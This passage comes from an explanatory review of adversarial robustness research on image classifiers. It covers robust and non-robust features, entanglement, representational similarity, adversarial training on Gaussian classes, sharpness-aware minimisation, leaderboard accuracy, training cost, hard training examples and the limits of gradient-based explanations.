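| Standard, random targets | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
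| Standard, rule-based targets | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

With a source budget of 1/4, the model trained with random targets classified 22.1% of the rebuilt images correctly. The robust feature leakage that Goh measured could produce a similar figure, so this result may not be good evidence of entanglement.

Rule-based targets avoid most of this problem, because a model that relies on robust features should then score below 10% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 12.8%. Springer and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on what entangled features contribute, since the model's robust features lower its accuracy.

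The effect is small, at 2.8 percentage points above chance. Sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain it, because guessing on 10,000 images would give 10% with a standard error of 0.3 points. But variation between training runs could matter, and the table gives only one accuracy for each model. The model was also only 11.9 points above chance on ordinary images, so it had learned few non-robust features that could have worked on the rebuilt images.

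Springer and colleagues found larger effects on a second dataset, a nine-class version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, using the smaller ResNet-20. At a source budget of 1/4, accuracy was 24.6% with random targets and 21.8% with rule-based ones, compared with about 11.1% for guessing. Entanglement therefore isn't unique to CIFAR-10, but two datasets and two ResNets are too few to establish how common it is.

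In the first row of the CIFAR-10 table, which may matter more for robust datasets, an ordinary model correctly classified 69.2% of the images rebuilt from a source with a budget of 1/2, although it had never trained on rebuilt images. Some of its robust features may have helped, but the result also means that a function with hardly any robustness can be accurate on images designed to contain only robust features. Standard training on such images includes nothing that would rule out such a function.

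Springer and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias might lead networks to rely on small, fragile parts of an object. For example, a network that can recognise a dog by its nose may never learn to use the whole animal. This would explain why standard training returns to non-robust features even if the rebuilt images contain no errors, but the experiments with rebuilt test sets did not test this explanation.

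### Similarity between robust models

The standard model correctly classified 69.2% of the images built from a robust source, but the adversarially trained model correctly classified only 9.93% of the images built from a standard source. The difference was much smaller on the nine-class ImageNet data, where the corresponding figures were 54.6% and 44.1%.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap between representations in more detail in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. Researchers usually compare two networks by showing both the same photographs and measuring how strongly their internal activations correlate. Jones describes the problem with this method in a blog post, *a better index of similarity*. If one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails, their activations still correlate on ordinary photographs, because most cats have both.

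Rebuilt images separate the two features. If the starting image is a toucan and the source is the tail network, the procedure gives the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. The tail network then responds as it would to a cat, but the ear network doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between pairs of nine ImageNet architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on rebuilt images.

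Jones and colleagues found that more robust networks were more similar to each other on rebuilt images, even across architectures. They suggested that robust training pushes networks towards a common set of representations. They also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and non-robust networks, which they took as evidence of entanglement. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently found high similarity between adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10, and lower similarity between models that had received different kinds of training.

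In a later replication, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) confirmed only part of this. They used four similarity measures on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On rebuilt images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary images, most measures showed a clear increase only on the full ImageNet. The models' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this.

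These results make it less likely that a robust dataset fails because it contains features peculiar to one source model, since another robust model would probably respond to much the same content. They also suggest testing the new model by comparing it with the source model on rebuilt images. If the new model had learned the source model's robust features, the two should be highly similar on these images. Low similarity would suggest that the new model fits the same labels in a different way.

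### Competing explanations of the robustness gap

Researchers have offered several explanations of the gap, and each makes a prediction that the existing experiments can test at least roughly.

| Explanation | Prediction | Closest result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features are not enough, and the model needs its own defence | Attacks should often leave predictive features unchanged | 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at 8/255, and 30.9% at 5/255 |
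| Non-robust features return because robust ones are made of them | Models taught the wrong robust features should still beat chance on rebuilt images | 12.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing |
| The construction is at fault | Building the images differently should close the gap | Starting from noise reduced the gap from 49.1 to 41.5 points at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 |
| The training recipe is at fault | Normal augmentation should close the gap | Augmentation raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 20.76% at the same $\ell_2$ budget |

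Li and colleagues hold the first view. If the weaknesses they mean are adversarial bugs, the ensemble scores contradict this view at 8/255 and allow it to be only a secondary part of the explanation at 5/255. But separately trained models can also share a weakness. The fragility that Frei and colleagues proved for clustered data would affect every model in an ensemble, so attacks that exploit it would score high.

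The final linear classifier can also be fragile, even when the units it uses are robust. Suppose two units in the representation layer, $u$ and $v$, both equal the label $y=\pm1$, and an attacker can shift each by at most 0.3. Both units are robust, because a shift that small can't change their sign. A classifier that computes $5u-4v$ gets every unmodified image right, because $5y-4y=y$. But the attacker can lower the score for the correct class by $0.3\times(5+4)=2.7$, from 1 to −1.7, which makes every answer wrong.

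Klabunde and colleagues found some evidence that standard training of the last layer alone can reduce robustness. They took adversarially trained ImageNet models and replaced the final linear classifiers with new ones trained on ordinary images, leaving the representations unchanged. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original ones had, but they were less accurate and somewhat less robust. The loss of robustness is probably too small to explain a fall from 61.6% to 2.0%.

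Crawford and colleagues' entanglement explanation fits more of the results. It accounts for the high scores at 8/255, the second-order images that look like their starting images, and the accuracy of ordinary models on rebuilt photographs. The evidence is weakest on how much of the gap entanglement explains. The 2.8-point effect shows that some fragile signals accompany robust patterns, but it does not show that these signals cause most of the failures. Superposition could also make separately trained copies of a model fragile in the same way, and the ensemble measure would not distinguish this from entanglement.

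Li and colleagues agree with Crawford and colleagues that standard training on the existing robust datasets is not enough to make a model robust, but the two groups disagree about what the resulting model has learned. Li and colleagues argue that robust features do not protect the model against other weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues think the model did not have to rely on the robust features, because the same images allow more than one way to predict the label.

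Flaws in the dataset's construction and entanglement between features may both help explain why fragile signals remain. Some may have survived only because the optimisation was imprecise, and a better procedure could remove them. Others may be inseparable from the robust pattern, as in the 100-pixel example, so no procedure could remove them without damaging it. Starting from noise improved the results, but the number of steps changed too, so the improvement doesn't show which kind of signal was removed.

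A mismatch between rebuilt and ordinary images can't fully explain the gap in robustness either, because the model that Ilyas and colleagues trained on rebuilt images was less robust than its source model even on those images.

The training recipe affects the outcome, as the results with random crops and the obfuscated gradients in Tsilivis and colleagues' networks show. But a poor recipe probably does not explain Crawford and colleagues' result at 8/255. They used ordinary augmentation, and PGD succeeded on nearly every image, so obfuscated gradients cannot have made it miss many adversarial examples. At 3/255, where the model kept 42.2% accuracy, a stronger attack might find some that PGD missed.

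The shifted-label test could separate some of these explanations. Crawford and colleagues made the perturbations with a standard model, but researchers could make them with the model trained on the robust dataset. If a new network trained on the perturbed images did well on ordinary photographs, the perturbations must have changed useful features. If it mostly predicted the shifted classes, the perturbations probably exploited a weakness that does not help with classification, even if an ensemble shared that weakness. Testing new networks with several architectures would show whether the features were useful only to ResNets.

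## Training methods that change which features a model uses

Editing the training images doesn't stop standard training from returning to non-robust features. Adversarial training changes the objective instead of the images, so that relying on a feature an attacker can reverse raises the loss. Ilyas and colleagues worked out this effect mathematically for two classes with normal (Gaussian) distributions.

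### Adversarial training on two Gaussian classes

In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is a normal random vector with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The learner estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that make the training data most probable, then predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates are independent, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance.

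In a simple example, two coordinates have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The first coordinate's sign matches the label $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ of the time. The second has a smaller mean but much less noise, so its sign matches $\Phi(0.2/0.1)=97.7\%$ of the time. Standard training gives the two coordinates weights of $1/1=1$ and $0.2/0.01=20$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 can move the second mean from 0.2 to −0.05, which flips its sign, but can move the first only from 1 to 0.75. The first feature is therefore robust and the second is non-robust.

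Their first theorem measures how much an attacker can raise the loss of the standard solution. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation, set by a constant $C$. In $d$ dimensions the extra loss is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d.$$

With $C=200$, the coordinate with variance 1 adds 0.01 to the loss and the coordinate with variance 0.01 adds 3. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps their total the same, the two coordinates would add only 0.04 together. Ilyas and colleagues proved that equal variances minimise the extra loss for any given total. The learner measures a change relative to the usual spread in that direction, while the attacker's penalty for a change of a given size is the same in every direction. A small perturbation can therefore have a large effect in a direction with little spread. The means don't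 appear in the formula because the loss measures how improbable an image is, not whether the classifier labels it correctly.

The second theorem gives the solution that adversarial training finds. It learns the same mean as standard training but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

The budget determines $\lambda$, and a larger budget means a smaller $\lambda$. For $\lambda=10$, the two learned variances are

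$$0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.1+0.25}=1.19,\qquad 0.005+0.1+\sqrt{0.001+0.000025}=0.137.$$

The attacks increase the first coordinate's variance by only 19% but the second's almost fourteenfold. The weights become $1/1.19=0.84$ and $0.2/0.137=1.46$, so the ratio of the second weight to the first falls from 20 to about 1.7. The next table also includes a weaker attacker. Training budgets are root-mean-square averages over the examples.

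| $\ell_2$ budget in training | $\lambda$ | Relative weight on second coordinate | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 98.7% | 49.9% |
| 0.06 | 100 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.29 | 10 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 79.8% |

Every row uses the same data. The adversarially trained model still uses the second coordinate, but much less, and its standard accuracy is lower as a result. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, a preference for some features that doesn't come from the data. The formula adds the same $1/\lambda$ to every variance because an $\ell_2$ attacker can move the input equally far in any direction. A different norm would impose a different preference.

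The second theorem holds only for small enough budgets and a simplified attacker, who shifts every example by the same linear rule and has to stay within the budget only on average. The simplification becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows, so a two-coordinate example can only illustrate the effect. Unlike a deep network, the Gaussian learner can't learn new features.

### Feature robustness in trained networks

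Adversarial training also makes the learned features harder to change in real networks. Crawford and colleagues' ensemble estimate of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes the features averaged 0.013 on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 0.051 after adversarial training. On SVHN, the average rose from 0.021 to 0.045.

Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone also made the models' features harder to change in the $\ell_2$ norm. The average $\ell_2$ perturbation rose from 0.38 to 1.61 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.65 to 1.03 on SVHN.

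An attacker can still change these features with a large enough perturbation. The CIFAR-10 average of 0.051 has a reported spread of ±0.024, and the lower end of that range, 0.027, is about 7/255, so a perturbation within the training budget of 8/255 is probably enough for some images. At 32/255, the model's accuracy was only 1.4%, and nearly all the successful attacks also affected separately trained copies of the model. However, 32/255 is about an eighth of the full pixel range, so the changes may be easy to see.

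Adversarial training also protects against adversarial bugs. The standard CIFAR-10 model had 94.1% accuracy on unmodified images. Attacks limited to 3/255 that barely affected its copies lowered its accuracy by about 36 percentage points. Such attacks lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only about 4 points, even at the larger limit of 5/255. Its higher robust accuracy therefore comes partly from more robust features and partly from fewer bugs.

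### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the network's weights during training instead of the images. With $w$ for the weights and $\rho$ for the size of the allowed change, its objective is

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}L(w+e,x,y)\Big].$$

Each update in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

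The objective of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles that of adversarial training, and SAM makes models slightly more robust. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM improved robustness to small perturbations without lowering standard accuracy. According to Crawford and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues took this as support for the idea that SAM leads networks to learn more robust features.

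A linear classifier shows why sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) may not discourage fragile features as adversarial training does. If the classifier's score is $w\cdot x$, changing the weights by up to $\rho$, as SAM does, can lower the score for the correct class by $\rho\lVert x\rVert_2$, however the weights are distributed. Changing the image by up to $\varepsilon$, as adversarial training does, can lower it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, which is large if a fragile coordinate has a large weight. Adversarial training therefore penalises such weights directly, while SAM doesn't. Deep networks are more complicated, so whether the same difference appears in them has to be measured.

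Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest feature-changing perturbation after each kind of training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | SVHN, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.021 | 0.65 |
| SAM | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.019 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 0.051 | 1.61 | 0.045 | 1.03 |

By this measure, SAM reduced the number of adversarial bugs but did not make the features more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 on the ensemble measure fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. If the SAM model's standard accuracy was also about 94.1%, these low-scoring attacks lowered accuracy by 17.7 points after standard training and 4.2 after SAM. Higher-scoring attacks lowered it by about 10 points after standard training and 11 after SAM. The reduction in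 bugs would then account for the whole improvement.

SAM might raise the ensemble scores used in this calculation without changing the cause of the failures, by making attacks on one copy more likely to fool the others. Earlier work cited by Crawford and colleagues links flatter loss landscapes to attacks that transfer better. The unchanged perturbation sizes are therefore better evidence that SAM doesn't produce more robust features.

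SAM also cannot replace adversarial training at the usual perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 7.5% at 3/255 and 0.6% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255.

### Accuracy, norms and current records

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

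| Images and budget | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

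These losses are approximate because Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact architecture of about half the models and used a related one. Keeping only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 figure to 13.96 points. The training recipes also differ, so adversarial training may not account for the whole loss. Crawford and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training, using the same settings. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 87.8%.

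The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had 45.8% against PGD, a weaker attack. Bunzel's comparison is from July 2026, but its 98 CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so its record is at least a year and a half old. The leaderboard's order isn't entirely clear, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Both models use the WideResNet-94-16 architecture.

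The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half that on CIFAR-10, so results on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. Even with the smaller budget, the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% standard accuracy, about 13 points below the best ordinary model.

One way to recover standard accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with a non-robust one, as Bai and colleagues did in MixedNUTS. Their model has the highest standard accuracy, 95.23%, of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison. This fits the view that non-robust features help classify unmodified images, although the comparison doesn't test where the extra accuracy comes from.

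A leaderboard score applies only to the norm and perturbation budget used in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models. If that is the accuracy lost when an attacker can choose among several norms, training against one norm leaves models with much less protection against attacks in others. Crawford and colleagues' $\ell_2$ measurements are consistent with this, because a feature can become harder to change in another norm and still be easy enough for an attacker to change.

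Adversarial training also protects less against larger perturbations. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training of a small ResNet with ten-step PGD gave 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy was 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Reducing the computing time

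The other main drawback of adversarial training is computing time. Standard training computes one gradient per update, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps computes seven more to find the perturbation, so each update takes about eight times as long.

Some methods save time by using only one attack step. Two of these, ZeroGrad and MultiGrad, reached 43.48% and 44.39% accuracy in the same 2025 comparison, two to four points below ten-step training. Single-step training can also fail abruptly when the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not a multi-step one, so evaluating it requires a stronger attack than the one used in training.

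Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, instead began with standard training and switched to adversarial training later. Using standard training for 20 of the 100 passes through the data reduced total training time by about 17%. This is close to the 17.5% expected with seven attack steps, since a standard pass takes one eighth as much computation as an adversarial one ($0.2\times 7/8=17.5\%$).

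On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.63% to 16.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.74% to 46.49% on MNIST. These baselines are weak by current standards, so it isn't clear that the method would help a leading model.

The networks became robust within a few passes after the switch to adversarial training. A network that starts with standard training, which tends to favour non-robust features, therefore doesn't have to keep relying on them. Wang and colleagues think that the first phase gives the network a useful structure that adversarial training can refine, but they didn't measure which features changed. Too long a first phase lowered robust accuracy. In one comparison, it was 40.13% with no standard phase, 40.17% when that phase took a fifth of training and 36.8% when it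 took half.

### Hard training examples

The outcome of adversarial training depends on which images the dataset contains, even when the images themselves are unchanged. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained new networks on either the 10,000 easiest images or the 10,000 hardest.

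| Training images | Standard training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for standard training, but nearly useless for adversarial training. Lee and colleagues concluded that hard images contain predictive non-robust features but few robust ones, so an adversarially trained network can fit them only by memorising them. They proved that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified mathematical model built on that assumption.

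The same pattern appeared with the full dataset. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy, which suggests that adversarial training had learned little of general use from their correct labels.

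Removing images lowers standard accuracy, so Lee and colleagues proposed keeping them and softening their labels. Ordinary labels give the correct class a target probability of 1. Their method lowers this target in proportion to the image's difficulty and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If the hardest image has a target of 0.8, an image halfway up the difficulty scale has a target of 0.9, with about 0.011 for each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Training then pushes the network less strongly to memorise images it can't classify robustly.

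At a budget of 8/255, softening labels according to difficulty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 54.03% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. Softening all labels equally gave only 51.99%, so accounting for difficulty matters. The researchers measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a different attack from AutoAttack, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

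PGD also overstated the gain in robustness on SVHN. Softening labels by difficulty raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under Adaptive Auto Attack.

### Explaining a model's decisions

The features a model uses also limit how well anyone can explain its decisions. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Some explanation methods add assumptions that make their output easier to read, such as a preference for smooth regions over scattered pixels, but Ilyas and colleagues think this hides signals the model uses. They conclude that solving the problem requires changing how the model is trained, not only the explanation method.

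In the Gaussian example, the standard classifier gets $1\times1=1$ of its score for an average input from the first coordinate and $20\times0.2=4$ from the second. If a person can see only the first coordinate, an explanation that mentions only that coordinate is easy to understand but leaves out 80% of the score. After adversarial training with $\lambda=10$, the same explanation leaves out about 26%.

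Researchers often explain an image classifier by displaying the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that affects the score most. Ilyas and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues' observation that the gradients of robust models tend to look more meaningful to people. A possible reason comes from a third theorem about the Gaussian model. Under this theorem, adversarial training aligns the gradient more closely with the line between the two class means when those means are the least favourable ones. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 76° to 49°.

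A more readable gradient may still be an incomplete explanation. The theorem covers only the worst case, and the line between two class averages may not match anything a person would recognise in a photograph. A gradient also describes only very small changes around one image. Adversarial training reduces reliance on non-robust features but doesn't eliminate it, as the remaining weight on the second coordinate shows. Testing whether an explanation is faithful still requires changing the highlighted part of the image and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted.

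Ilyas and colleagues' claim also applies more strongly to some kinds of explanation than to others. A heat map that marks a cat's whiskers may correctly locate the model's evidence, even if the model responds to a faint contrast there that a person wouldn't notice. The map would then mislead viewers about the feature, because they will assume that the model recognises whiskers as a person does. SAM probably wouldn't help, since it removes blind spots but leaves the features as fragile as before.
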